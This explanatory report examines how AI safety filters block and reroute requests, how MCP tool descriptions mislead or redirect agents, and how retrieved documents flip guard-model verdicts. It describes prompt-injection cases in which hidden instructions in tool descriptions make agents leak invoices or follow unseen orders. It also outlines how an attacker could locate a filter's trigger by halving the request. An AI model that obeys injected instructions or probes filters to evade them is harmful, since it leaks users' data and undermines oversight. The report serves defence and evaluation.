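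Developers who write their own retry software get the same advice, to stay with the fallback model for the rest of the conversation. Users of Opus 5 can turn automatic switching off. Anthropic then pauses the conversation when the filter fires, and the user can edit the message and retry or send it to a less capable model. Editing helps if the trigger is in that message, but it would not have helped Loukides, whose trigger was earlier in the conversation.

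## Anthropic's block notices, refusal codes and charges: what users learn and who is blamed

Anthropic tells users of the Fable models that its filters check everything the model reads, including web search results, files, memory and content from connectors, so text the user never typed can cause a block. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* makes the same disclosure for newer Opus models.

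The disclosure does little to help users find out what caused a particular block. Someone with dozens of saved memories and several connectors learns only that something in them may have triggered it.

### What a blocked user or developer receives

When a request falls back to a weaker model in one of Anthropic's own apps, the user should see a notice of the switch and a label naming the model that answered. The app then stays on the weaker model for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. Anthropic warns that the filter may then fire again while the original request is still in the conversation, and says that editing the previous message often helps.

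A user who knows the routing rules can also use the model name in the label to guess what the filter detected. The Fable models currently send biology and chemistry requests to Opus 5 and offensive cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8. Guessing is harder on Opus 5.5, where requests about biology and about building advanced AI models both go to Opus 5.

Developers who build on Anthropic's models get more detail. Their software receives a stop reason of "refusal", a category and a short explanation. The category determines whether Anthropic charges for a request that it blocks before the model produces any output.

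| Category | What the filter suspects | Charged if blocked before any output |
|---|---|---|
| cyber | Help with malware or exploits | No |
| bio | Help with biological harm, such as dangerous lab methods | Yes |
| frontier_llm | Help with developing competing AI models | Yes |
| reasoning_extraction | An attempt to make the model write out its internal reasoning | Yes |
| general_harms | Another area of the usage policy | No |
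| null | No named category applies | No |

The explanation may add little to the category. Anthropic's example is "This request was declined because it could enable cyber harm." When the category is null, the explanation is too. According to Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide*, the model's own refusals have the same stop reason as the filter's, and developers tell them apart by the category. A developer who receives a null category may therefore not know whether the filter or the model declined the request.

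None of the documented fields identifies the passage that triggered the filter. Anthropic's sample code sends Fable 5 the words "Hello, Claude". In a sample response on the same page, Fable 5 has declined a request under "cyber", and Opus 4.8 answers "Hi! How can I help you today?" The example is made up, but a developer who got this response would face Famulare's problem. They would learn the suspected subject, both models' names and how many tokens each one read, but not what in the request triggered the filter.

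Anthropic's advice is more specific for one refusal category, reasoning_extraction. It tells developers to check their system prompts, skills and tool descriptions, because any of these may ask the model to write out its reasoning. A tool with an input field for the model's reasoning is a common cause. If rewording doesn't help, developers can contact support with the request ID.

People who use Claude through another company's app may learn less than either group, because the developer decides what to show them. Automatic fallback is off by default for developers. A refusal arrives as a technically successful response, so software that checks only for errors won't detect it. Turns that sticky routing sends straight to the weaker model carry no fallback marker, so the developer has to check the usage record to see which model answered.

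OpenAI's notices seem no more precise. *Guardian false positive crisis* (2026), a commentator's article about Codex, describes two outcomes when OpenAI's cybersecurity filter flags a request. Either an older model, GPT-5.2, answers in place of GPT-5.6 Sol, or OpenAI hides the response and warns that the account has been "flagged for potentially high-risk cyber activity". This warning names a type of activity but doesn't identify any text. The article infers from the filter's behavior that it judges the whole conversation.

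The wording of a notice also suggests who is at fault. The Codex warning refers to the account, while the error Loukides saw referred to "this message". Both are misleading if the trigger was in a fetched web page.

### The hidden safeguards of June 2026

Companies have a reason to keep their notices vague, since attackers read them too. Anthropic made this argument in June 2026 while apologizing for a safeguard it had hidden completely.

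At launch, Fable 5 had filters for cybersecurity, biology and distillation, and a fourth safeguard for work on frontier AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. When the fourth filter detected such work, Fable 5 still answered, but Anthropic limited the quality of the answer without telling the user. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* points out that Anthropic described this safeguard in the model's system card but not in the launch announcement.

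Hyrax lists the methods as prompt changes, steering vectors (adjustments to the model's activations) and parameter-efficient fine-tuning (training a small number of the model's parameters). Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported reactions to the limits. Dean Ball, a former White House technology policy adviser, called the practice "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behavior. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic could use its best model for AI research while undermining others who tried to do the same. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, complained that the limits would affect people who develop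 AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease.

Anthropic reversed the policy within two days of the launch. In a June 11 statement, it promised that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 every time and that developers would receive a reason. It called the hidden version "the wrong tradeoff" and apologized.

The statement also explained why Anthropic had originally hidden the safeguard. People can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one can have a narrower target, which allowed Anthropic to release the model quickly with very few false positives. Anthropic expected more false positives once the safeguard was visible, until it had improved the classifiers.

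Keeping blocks secret lets a company block a narrower set of requests. Suppose one of the 64 passages in a request triggers the filter. If blocks are visible, an attacker can send half of the passages, see whether the filter fires, and keep halving. Six requests are enough to find the trigger, and the attacker can then reword it until it passes. To guard against this, the company must also block many harmless requests that resemble the forbidden one.

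If the filter only makes answers worse, the attacker has to detect the difference in quality. Suppose normal answers fail some test 20% of the time and weakened answers fail it 40% of the time. The attacker needs about 80 runs of each version to tell them apart reliably, and has to do this at every step.

But secrecy also keeps innocent users from finding the cause of a problem. Someone whose connector triggers a visible filter can identify the connector by the same halving procedure, while someone who gets a secretly weakened answer has no reason to look for one. Outsiders also can't easily check the claim of very few false positives, because the people affected don't know they have something to report. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the visible notices but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals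 altogether.

The same argument weighs against naming the passage that triggers a block, since naming it would save an attacker those six requests. A company could instead name only the kind of source: the message, a memory, a connector or a file. An attacker who wrote all four could find the source in two requests anyway. An ordinary user, who can't see some of the sources, would learn where to look.

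### Did Claude Code show its early biology fallbacks?

Sources disagree about whether users of Claude Code saw the biology fallbacks at launch. In the report that Claburn quotes, Famulare called his fallback a "silent switch to Opus 4.8". Hyrax also writes that Claude Code switched models without notifying the user and that Anthropic reversed this decision within 48 hours.

Goldman reports the opposite, that the biology and cybersecurity restrictions came with a visible notification from the start. This fits Anthropic's statement, in which the company promised to make the AI development fallbacks visible in the same way as those for "cyber and bio". Constellation Research quotes Anthropic promising a notice and a label in several products, including Claude Code, but the quotation dates from after the backlash began. A reporter for Business Insider's *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block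 Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026) asked about cancer and got a notification, but the account doesn't mention Claude Code.

*Claude’s Benchmark Problems* offers a partial explanation. Claude Code recorded each switch as a separate event in its log and left the text of the answer unchanged, so professional testers had to search the logs to learn which model had answered. Someone who ran Claude Code automatically and read only the answers would have called the switch silent, even if Anthropic had built a notice for interactive users. Famulare gave the event's technical name, `model_refusal_fallback`, so he had evidently seen some record of it.

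Hyrax seems to have confused two policies, since the reversal Anthropic announced concerned only the AI development safeguard. Anthropic probably meant the biology fallbacks to be visible, but the evidence doesn't establish what a person using Claude Code interactively saw on launch day.

### Finding a cause by removal

Since notices don't identify the trigger, users have to look for it by removing one part of the context at a time. This is what lawyers call the but-for test, under which something is a cause if the result would not have happened without it.

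Suppose a filter adds up a score for each part of a request and blocks any total above 0.5. A user asks for a packing list, which scores zero. A stored memory that she is studying toxicology adds 0.3, and a connector to a database of poisons adds another 0.3, so the filter blocks the request. Removing either the memory or the connector would lower the total to 0.3 and end the block. If she removes the connector first, she may blame it alone, even though the block also depended on the memory.

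Now suppose her project folder is named after a toxin and adds a further 0.3.

| Context in the request | Total score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Memory and connector | 0.6 | Blocked |
| Either one alone | 0.3 | Allowed |
| Memory, connector and folder | 0.9 | Blocked |
| Any two of the three | 0.6 | Blocked |
| Any one of the three | 0.3 | Allowed |

Removing any one of the three parts leaves a score of 0.6, so the block remains. The test doesn't identify any cause, even though the three parts together account for the whole score.

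She can do better by leaving out each part whose removal doesn't end the block. She removes the memory first and the block remains, so she leaves the memory out. Removing the connector then ends the block, so she puts the connector back. The same happens with the folder. She concludes that the connector and the folder caused the block, but she ruled out the memory only because she tested it first. Starting with nothing and adding parts back one at a time has a similar flaw, because the block returns with whichever part she adds second.

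Averaging over every possible order solves this. Each of the three parts comes second in a third of the orders, so each gets a third of the blame. This average is called the Shapley value, after the economist Lloyd Shapley. It is fair but takes a lot of computation. A context with ten parts has 1,024 possible combinations, whereas the simple test needs eleven runs, one with everything present and ten with one part missing. A real filter may also react to combinations of parts in ways that a sum doesn't capture.

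The company could do this much more easily because it can see the scores. If removing the memory lowered the score from 0.9 to 0.6 and the request was still blocked, the user would see two identical blocks, while the company would know that the memory had contributed 0.3.

The visible message also counts toward the total, so following Anthropic's advice to edit it sometimes works. Suppose the message scores 0.25 and a memory adds 0.3, and the filter blocks the request at 0.55. If the user rewords the message so that it scores 0.1, the total falls to 0.4 and the request goes through. The user may then blame the original wording, although the filter would have allowed it in an account without that memory. If the memory and a connector each add 0.3, they total 0.6 without the message, and the request stays blocked however the user rewords it.

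### Who could have prevented the block

Part of the context can cause a block even if the person who wrote it did nothing wrong. Blame depends more on who could have prevented the mistake with reasonable effort and who knew enough to try.

Users choose which services to connect and can disconnect them. But they often can't see which memories the software has attached to a message, and they don't know how the filter scored any of it. Disconnecting a service may also defeat the purpose of using the assistant, as it would for an epidemiologist who connected a disease database to ask about diseases.

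The connector's author could choose a blander name than the one on Famulare's disease server, but the connector would then work less well, because the model relies on names and descriptions to choose the right tool. The author also can't know which words currently trigger each company's filter.

The memory system deserves more of the blame when it attaches a note unrelated to the request. The toxicology note was irrelevant to a packing list, and a more selective system would have left it out. A company that runs both the memory and the filter is responsible for how they work together. The suspect phrase in Loukides's skill is a similar case, because Claude wrote it.

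Application developers assemble the request, so they can reword a system prompt, remove an old turn or set up a fallback. In the thread *Opus 4.7 "blocked under Anthropic's Usage Policy"*, a reply on Cursor's behalf said that the block came from Anthropic and that Cursor couldn't influence the decision. Cursor doesn't decide the verdict, but its software has some influence on the result because it helps select the chat history and code that the filter reads.

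The case for holding someone responsible is strongest for the filter's provider, which sets the threshold, sees the scores and is the only party that can change the verdict. Anthropic largely accepted this for biology in August, when it acknowledged that it had knowingly launched a filter that would block many legitimate users. The danger of misuse is a serious reason for a broad filter, but it doesn't follow that people it blocks by mistake should bear the consequences.

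Providers can reply that they can't test every server name in every combination. If they alone were blamed, developers would also have little reason to keep irrelevant, alarming text out of their requests. The lawsuit Raine v. OpenAI concerns legal liability for the opposite failure, in which safeguards allegedly did too little.

### Who bears the cost now

Users and developers bear most of the immediate burden. Without a fallback model, the task stops, and Loukides lost the use of a whole session. With a fallback, a weaker model does the work. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that on Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed itself, while Opus 4.8 passed 17.6% of the tasks that Fable 5's safeguards diverted to it. The two groups contained different tasks, so the gap isn't a clean measure of how much the switch lowers performance.

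Anthropic charges the normal price for requests that it blocks under the biology, AI development and reasoning categories, even if the model produced nothing. If a block in any category interrupts an answer, Anthropic charges for the input and for what the model had already written. The fallback model's answer costs extra, though Anthropic usually credits the cost of loading the conversation into that model's cache. Blocked requests that cost nothing still count against the developer's rate limit.

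Charging for blocked requests is meant to make large-scale probing expensive, which follows from the argument about visible safeguards. For an innocent developer who pays by the token, the charge grows with the length of the unseen context. In the Claude Code measurement described earlier, a greeting was sent as part of a request of 28,407 tokens. If a biology filter blocked a request of that size, the developer would pay for all of it, less any discount for cached text.

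Anthropic justifies charging in these categories by saying that false positives are rare there, but it has described this in two ways. Its help page refers to the lowest false positive rates as of September 2026, while its developer documentation refers to low volumes of false positives. The volume can be low even when a large share of flags are wrong. At the 0.03% flag rate that Anthropic estimated in June for AI development, a million requests would produce 300 flags. If half of those were mistakes, there would be only 150 false positives.

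The filters on the Fable models are meant to block a large fraction of biology requests that could serve either good or harmful purposes. A virologist with a legitimate request may therefore pay for a refusal that Anthropic counts as correct rather than as a false positive.

Anthropic doesn't charge for cybersecurity requests that it blocks before any output. It warns Fable users to expect high fallback rates even on routine security work, so it gives up revenue in an area where mistakes are likely to be common.

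Blocks may also affect how a company treats an account. To reduce false positives on the Opus models, Anthropic considers "a range of account trust signals", which it doesn't list. The verdict can therefore depend on the account as well as on C and m, so a colleague who repeats a removal test from another account may get a different result.

Account history can also make filters stricter. According to Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety*, the company may temporarily apply more sensitive filters to users who repeatedly violate its policies, and it lifts them after a period with few or no violations. The document doesn't specify whether mistaken blocks count as violations. If they do, a user with a fixed context could stay under the stricter filters indefinitely, because those filters might block every later message. A user who runs dozens of removal tests would also produce traffic that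 looks much like an attacker's.

Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* explains that warnings to developers depend on the amount of violating behavior across the whole account. A tool description that triggers the filter for all of an app's customers could therefore count against the developer many times.

The appeals Anthropic describes on that page are for bans, suspended organizations and warnings. For a single mistaken block, Anthropic told users in June to run `/feedback` in Claude Code or click thumbs-down on the fallback, and told developers to submit a safeguard appeal form. Anthropic uses these reports to tune the classifiers, so a report may help future users more than the person who files it. OpenAI requires people who appeal an account warning to supply their user and organization IDs and any relevant details about their usage, according to its *Why did I receive a warning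 about my account*.

Figures exist for bans but not for blocks. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) lists 690,000 banned accounts, 35,000 appeals and 1,000 overturned bans for the first half of 2025, so about 3% of appeals succeeded. That 3% isn't the error rate for bans, because there were only about 5% as many appeals as bans, and many people who didn't appeal may have known they had broken the rules.

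Verification programs let some users avoid mistaken blocks without having to work out what triggered them. Besides the program for security work, Anthropic runs a Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives approved organizations access to its most capable models for internal research and development. A research institute with a disease database may qualify, but a freelance programmer who connects the same database to make a chart for a newspaper probably would not.

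## Tool descriptions that misstate or redirect what a tool does

Famulare suspected that the name of a connected server was enough to trigger a filter. Servers also supply tool descriptions, which the model uses to decide when to use a tool and what to send it. A carelessly written description can lead the model to a bad choice, and a malicious one can give it instructions that the user never sees.

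### Why approval comes too late

An assistant fetches tool descriptions when it connects to a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server, and the model reads them before it chooses a tool. MCP's *Tools* (2026), part of the current standard, recommends that applications ask the user to confirm operations and that a person always be able to refuse a tool call. By the time a confirmation prompt appears, the model has already read the description and acted on it.

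The security company Trail of Bits warned in *Jumping the line* (April 2025) that a malicious server can influence a model before anyone uses the server's tools. Its researchers put hidden instructions in one tool's description, and the assistants they tested, including Claude Desktop, followed those instructions while using other tools. The confirmation prompt would then name a tool that the user may have good reason to trust. If a description makes the model write less secure code or play down a security warning, no prompt appears, because the result is ordinary text.

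A confirmation prompt can still prevent harm if the user notices something odd in it, and the standard recommends showing users what a tool is about to receive. Trail of Bits doubts this is reliable. Many programming assistants let users turn confirmation off, and people often ask for help with subjects they don't know well enough to spot a bad command.

The model also can't dismiss a description just because it contains instructions. Anthropic asks developers to explain when the model should use a tool, so an honest description may well include a sentence like "Use this before answering questions about stock prices." On Anthropic's servers, an outsider's description appears in the same system prompt as the developer's instructions, which the model is supposed to obey.

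### How often descriptions are wrong

A tool's description can mislead unintentionally, for example when a developer changes the code and forgets to update the text. In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for mismatches between descriptions and code in 19,200 tools from 2,214 Python servers.

Their software, DCIChecker, collected each tool's description and code, including other functions that the code called, up to three levels deep. It then asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 in separate prompts whether the two were consistent and whether they were inconsistent. If the answers conflicted, the model compared the reasons for each and made a final decision. In a sample of 400 tools that the researchers checked by hand, asking only whether the description and code were consistent found 47% of the mismatches. Asking only whether they were inconsistent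 found all of them, but about a fifth of the tools it flagged had no mismatch.

DCIChecker found mismatches in 1,907 tools, which is 9.93% of all the tools and 11.20% of the 17,030 that had a description. Mismatches appeared in 35% of the servers, but 183 servers with three or more each accounted for 60% of the total.

The true rate is probably somewhat higher. Half of the 400 hand-checked tools were ones that DCIChecker had flagged, and 8 of those 200 flags were mistakes. The other half were tools it had passed, and 5 of those 200 had mismatches. Applying these error rates to all the tools with descriptions gives

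1,907 × 192/200 + 15,123 × 5/200 ≈ 1,831 + 378 = 2,209

or about 13%. This is a rough estimate, since the second term depends on only five cases. It also implies that DCIChecker finds about 83% of mismatches in practice. Shi and colleagues report 97%, but that figure comes from the hand-checked sample, where flagged tools were far more common than in the full collection.

The most common problem, at 35.4% of cases, was a tool that did less than its description promised. Undeclared side effects, such as changing files or sending data elsewhere, made up 24.8% of cases, or about 2.8% of tools with descriptions. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that one tool in ten secretly does something harmful, although some of the cases were serious.

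| What the description promised | What the code did |
|---|---|
| Local weather forecasts | Looked up exchange rates |
| Submits a trading order after the user approves it | Submitted the order without asking |
| Converts a PDF file on the user's computer | Uploaded the file to an outside service |
| Repeats a message | Repeated it and added a secret key |

A wrong tool description can make a model less cautious. For example, the model may be less likely to request the user's approval if the trading tool's description wrongly says that the tool will do so.

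In an earlier study, *Don't believe everything you read*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared the code of 10,240 servers with their README files and other published documentation. In 1,393 servers, or 13.6%, the match between code and documentation was below 80%. This figure isn't comparable with the one from Shi and colleagues because it counts servers instead of tools and excludes features that are documented but missing from the code. A model may never receive a README file, so the result is more informative about what people can learn when they choose a server. The documentation for one financial server, for example, left out the functions that place and cancel trades.

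Popularity only partly predicted accuracy. The worst mismatches affected 3.5% of servers with fewer than ten GitHub stars, which users give to projects they like, and none of the 19 servers with at least 10,000. But only 4 of those 19 matched completely, compared with 53% of the servers with fewer than ten stars, perhaps because popular projects have more functions to document.

Descriptions can also be wrong about details. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) reports that 3,449 of 10,831 servers gave the wrong meaning for at least one input, which could make a model send the wrong data to the right tool.

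### Deliberate redirection

Attackers can exploit a model's reliance on tool descriptions. According to The Hacker News (2026), the MCPTox benchmark of August 2025 tested manipulated descriptions with 45 real servers and 20 models. The attack worked up to 72.8% of the time, and the models almost never refused. Those models are more than a year old, so the rate may differ for current ones.

Microsoft (2026) described on June 30 how an altered tool description could leak a company's data. In its scenario, a finance team's agent uses an outside tool to check suppliers' bank details. A developer changes the tool's description but not its name or the summary shown to users. When an analyst asks a routine question about a supplier, the agent gives a normal answer but also collects unrelated unpaid invoices and sends a summary of them to the tool's server.

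The agent had permission for every step. The team had approved the tool, the analyst was allowed to read the invoices, and the server was on the list of permitted destinations. Microsoft reports attacks of this type against a growing range of business agents in 2026, but it names no victim, and the invoice case is an illustration.

An attacker can also change a tool's code without changing its description. In September 2025, the company Koi Security found that postmark-mcp, a package for sending email, had begun secretly copying every message to an attacker. The Hacker News reports that the first fifteen releases were harmless and that the attack required one added line of code.

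### What a filter can detect

A filter that reads only the visible message would flag nothing in Microsoft's scenario, because the analyst asked an ordinary question. If the filter also read the tool call, it might detect that the agent was sending invoices nobody had asked about. It could block that call, but it wouldn't identify the tool description as the cause, and the description could still influence the next call.

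A filter that reads tool descriptions may still miss instructions that redirect a tool. A classifier trained to detect biological weapons or malware is unlikely to flag an instruction about invoices, but it might flag an accurate description of a disease database. Filtering descriptions can therefore produce more false positives without catching redirection, unless the developer also trains the filter to recognize instructions that don't belong in a description.

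Microsoft recommends Prompt Shields, its separate check for instructions hidden in outside text, and suggests using it to look for imperative language in tool descriptions. Legitimate descriptions also include instructions about when to use a tool, so this check will raise false alarms. Suppose 10 of 10,000 descriptions are malicious, and a scanner catches 9 of them but also flags 5% of the legitimate ones. It would raise about 510 alerts, and only 9 would be for malicious descriptions.

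The harm from those false alarms depends on when the scanner runs. If it checks every request and blocks whatever it flags, one accurate but suspicious-looking description could make an assistant unusable, as Famulare's fixed context apparently did. Someone would only need to spend a few minutes reviewing the same mistake if the scanner checked descriptions only when they were new or had changed.

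A filter that reads only text can't catch every mismatch between a tool's description and its code. The PDF converter uploads the file inside a program that neither the model nor the filter reads, so the user's message, the description and the tool call could all be consistent. The tool that added a secret key is easier to catch because the key appears in its result.

Existing security scanners also find few of these mismatches. Shi and colleagues tested several on 197 confirmed cases. Agent Scan, which checks MCP servers for security risks, flagged 50, and two general code scanners flagged 34 and 5. This comparison favors DCIChecker because it had found 192 of the 197 cases. But on 280 mismatches that the researchers created for testing, DCIChecker caught 263 and Agent Scan caught 69.

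### Reviewing and freezing descriptions

Trail of Bits recommended that users read tool descriptions before the model does and receive an alert whenever one changes. *We built the security layer MCP always needed* (Trail of Bits, 2025) later announced a program for this, mcp-context-protector. It sits between an assistant and an MCP server and works with any application that supports MCP. It blocks everything from the server, including the descriptions, until the user reads and approves the full text, and then it saves a copy. If a description later differs from the copy, the program blocks it until the user approves the new version. If the server's general instructions change, the program blocks the whole server.

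This gives users a lot to read, since fifty descriptions as long as the seven in the Codex measurement would come to about 30,000 tokens. Trail of Bits acknowledges that people who face frequent updates will start to miss signs of an attack or stop using the tool. For servers that change often, it suggests that an organization's security engineers do the reviewing.

OpenAI uses a similar system for ChatGPT workspaces, the accounts that companies and schools manage for their members. According to OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT keeps a "frozen" snapshot of the tools and inputs that an administrator approved. Later changes take effect only after an administrator reviews and publishes them. On enterprise and education plans, administrators see what changed in each existing tool, and new tools stay off until someone enables them. The snapshot probably includes the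 wording of tool descriptions, because administrators have to refresh the list to get updated definitions, though OpenAI doesn't say so outright.

Freezing a tool's description can cause calls to fail after a developer changes the tool and honestly updates its description, because the frozen copy is then inaccurate. ChatGPT doesn't notify the administrator that an update needs review, and the error message doesn't prompt the user to ask for one.

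In ChatGPT's developer mode, users manage tools themselves. Each app has a page where they can turn tools on or off and load new descriptions. ChatGPT now also reads general instructions from the server along with its tool descriptions, so there is more text to review.

Microsoft advises customers to review changes to tool descriptions as carefully as changes to a system prompt. It also recommends enabling only the tools an agent needs and requiring human approval for actions with serious consequences. Customers have to set up these protections, and Microsoft warns that in some configurations a changed description takes effect without a new review.

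The MCP standard leaves most protection against misleading tool descriptions to applications. Its 2025 version acknowledges that the protocol can't enforce its own security principles (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The list of changes for July 2026 doesn't include a requirement that descriptions stay the same after approval (Model Context Protocol, 2026). An assistant can ask a server to announce changes to its tools, but a malicious server could change a description without announcing it. To catch this, the assistant's software would have to compare the old and new text itself.

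The standard also lets servers attach short labels to their tools, such as "read-only" or "destructive". Model Context Protocol (2026) states that these labels are hints, which applications must not trust unless they come from a trusted server. By default, a tool without labels counts as potentially destructive. An application that uses the labels to decide when to ask for approval will therefore show extra prompts for an honest developer's unlabeled tools. An attacker can avoid those prompts by marking a harmful tool as read-only.

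Another proposal, the Extended Tool Definition Interface, would add digital signatures to descriptions. Signatures can show who published a description and whether anyone else has altered it, but developers would need a system for managing the keys. Signatures also wouldn't prevent the attack in Microsoft's scenario if the developer who made the change was authorized to sign it.

Freezing or signing a description doesn't stop the code from changing. If the description of postmark-mcp stayed the same when the attack began, comparing descriptions would not have revealed the attack. Someone who runs a server on their own computer can keep an approved version of the whole program, but if another company runs the server, that company can replace the code at any time without changing the approved description.

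## Guard models shown retrieved documents: the flip-rate study

Assistants often retrieve context, including stored memories, by searching a collection for the best matches to a request. This method, called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), lets a model use manuals, company policies or news that were not in its training data. Unlike malicious tool descriptions, most of these documents are harmless, so a safety filter should give the same verdict with or without them.

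*RAG Makes Guardrails Unsafe?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether retrieved documents change guard models' verdicts. The researchers gave each guard the same request twice, once alone and once with passages from Wikipedia, and counted how often the verdict changed.

Three of the five guards were versions 2, 3 and 4 of Meta's Llama Guard. The other two, GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B, are general-purpose models from OpenAI, which the researchers turned into guards by giving them Llama Guard's instructions. The researchers used 6,795 harmful queries from seven public test sets. For each query, they ran a keyword search over 27.9 million chunks of Wikipedia, each usually at least 1,000 characters long, and put the five best matches into the user's message with the query.

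The researchers tested each guard both as an input guard, which judged the query, and as an output guard, which judged a model's response to the query. Eight language models wrote 54,179 responses, all with the documents available. The output guard judged each response twice, once with the documents in its own input and once without, so any change in its verdict was a direct effect of the documents. The guards ran at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output, so chance explains few of the changes.

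### How to count a flip

In the notation used earlier, a guard's verdict flips when f(C, m) ≠ f(nothing, m), where C is now the set of documents. The flip rate is

flip rate = number of flips / number of cases

Nobody needs to know the right verdicts to calculate this, so a company could measure it on its own traffic. If the right verdict is known, flips divide into two kinds. A negative flip turns a right verdict wrong, and a positive flip turns a wrong verdict right. As shares of all cases, they give

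flip rate = negative flips + positive flips

change in error rate = negative flips − positive flips

Here is an invented example with ten harmful queries, all of which the guard should block.

| Verdict on the query alone | Verdict with documents | Queries | Kind of flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | Block | 5 | None |
| Block | Allow | 3 | Negative |
| Allow | Block | 1 | Positive |
| Allow | Allow | 1 | None |

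The flip rate is 40%, and three quarters of the flips are negative. The guard misses two harmful queries without documents and four with them.

If the two kinds of flip were equally common, the error rate wouldn't change. A company that tracked only accuracy wouldn't notice the flips, but users would find that the filter blocked a request in one account and allowed the same request in another.

### What the documents changed

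Input guards changed their verdict on 10.9% of the harmful queries on average. The rate ranged from 3% to 24% and was highest for Llama Guard 4, the newest of the three Llama Guards. On average, 72% of the flips were negative, meaning the guard blocked the query when it appeared alone but allowed it with the documents.

She and her colleagues also report that the share of harmful queries the guards missed rose by 7.3 percentage points. Combined with the flip rate, this implies negative flips in 9.1% of cases and positive flips in 1.8%, so about 83% of all flips were negative. The 72% is probably a plain average of the five guards' own shares, which gives Llama Guard 4 the same weight as the others even though it flips far more often.

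Output guards flipped their verdicts in 8.4% of cases, with a range of 5% to 15%. The responses had no labels, so the researchers read 150 flipped verdicts on responses to harmful queries, 30 for each guard, and judged that 64% had changed for the worse. The share was 80% for Llama Guard 4 but 33% for Llama Guard 3, whose flips were more often improvements. If the sample is typical, the documents lowered accuracy by about 8.4 × (0.64 − 0.36), or 2.4 percentage points. The documents therefore mostly made output guards less consistent, moving mistakes from some responses to others.

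A guard that was stable when checking inputs could be unstable when checking outputs. GPT-oss-20B had the second-lowest flip rate as an input guard and the highest as an output guard. Llama Guard 4 was the least stable of the Llama Guards on inputs but the most stable on outputs. Flip rates also depended on which model wrote the response. Responses from Google's Gemma 7B produced the fewest flips in Llama Guard 2 and 4 but the most in GPT-oss-20B.

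Most of the effect appeared with just one document. GPT-oss-20B, as an output guard, flipped in 12.4% of cases with one document and 15.5% with eight. For the other output guards, going from one document to many added 0.7 to 1.5 percentage points. But the software also wrapped the query in a template that told the model to answer using its own knowledge and the passages. The tests used one to ten documents and never tried the template without any, so the template may have caused some of the flips credited to the first document.

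The relevance of the retrieved passages had a modest effect on flip rates. When the researchers replaced the matching passages with random ones, flip rates fell by 1.4 to 2.6 points for four of the five output guards. Among input guards, flip rates fell for three and rose for Llama Guard 2 and Llama Guard 4.

### Do harmless documents push a guard towards "safe"?

She et al. interpret the input results as a bias in which harmless text around a query makes the whole message look safer. The 72% figure seems to support this, but random flips could produce it too. Suppose a guard correctly blocks 80% of harmful queries, and adding documents gives each verdict a 10% chance of reversing. Then 8% of cases flip from "unsafe" to "safe" and 2% flip the other way. The documents favor neither verdict, but 80% of the flips are negative because the guard started with more correct verdicts than wrong ones.

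Safe queries provide a better test because noise and bias should affect them differently. Noise should add errors here too, by making the guard block queries it had allowed, while a bias towards "safe" should remove errors. On 1,569 harmless queries, about 14% of the input verdicts flipped, mostly towards the correct "safe". This supports the bias explanation but isn't conclusive, because the queries came from XSTest and OR-Bench-Hard, two collections of harmless requests chosen because they sound dangerous. If a guard had wrongly blocked more than half of them to begin with, noise would also have produced mostly corrections.

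The output results don't show the same bias. Besides the 150 flips already mentioned, the researchers checked 50 on responses to safe queries. Of these 200 flips, 107 went from "unsafe" to "safe" and 93 went the other way. Two hundred tosses of a fair coin would split at least this unevenly about 36% of the time.

The set-up may explain the difference. The documents were inside the user's message, so they made up most of the text an input guard had to judge. An output guard had to judge the response, which contained no added passages.

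The input results run in the opposite direction from Famulare's blocked greeting. The two are compatible if Llama Guard classifies inputs as if averaging over all the text, while the filter on Fable 5 reacted to the most suspicious passage.

### When the context should change the verdict

The study treats every flip as a failure of robustness, on the grounds that a general-purpose guard should judge the harm in a query or response regardless of the documents. This is fair for its data, because each query was complete and its harmfulness didn't depend on a passage from Wikipedia. The same rule would be bad for a message such as "Explain the second document step by step", whose harmfulness depends on whether the document is, for example, a bread recipe or instructions for a nerve agent.

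*When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (2026) describes 24 situations in which a normally cautious action becomes harmful because circumstances have changed. In one, an AI agent proposes to log a problem and wait for the on-call engineer when it should stop the process immediately. A judge given both the proposed action and the current state of the system caught all 24 harmful actions and allowed all 24 correct ones. A different model used as the judge also caught every harmful action but wrongly blocked one correct one. Three other filters, including Llama Guard 4, saw only the action, and the paper concludes that standard guards miss such cases.

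There were only twenty-four cases, and the added information was exactly what the judge needed. Five encyclopedia passages chosen by keyword are a much harder test of whether a guard can tell relevant context from irrelevant context. The flip rate therefore measures error well only where someone has established that the context shouldn't matter.

### Two attempted remedies

She et al. first tried to reduce flips with more reasoning. The main tests had run both GPT-oss models on the lowest reasoning setting, which keeps the chain of thought short. On the highest setting, GPT-oss-120B flipped about 0.5 points less often as an input guard and 1.5 points less often as an output guard. The researchers left out GPT-oss-20B because it used up its token allowance before reaching a verdict in about 20% of cases. Reasoning at length on every message would also make each reply slower and more expensive.

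The researchers then rewrote the guards' instructions. The original instructions were to assess the last user message, which included the documents, so a guard that reacted to a disturbing passage about a massacre was arguably following them. In the new version, the researchers explained that the message might include retrieved documents and told the guard to ignore them and classify only the user's request.

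The instruction reduced flips for all five output guards and three of the five input guards. But for four of the five input guards, a larger share of the remaining flips were negative, because the instruction had removed proportionally more of the helpful flips than the harmful ones.

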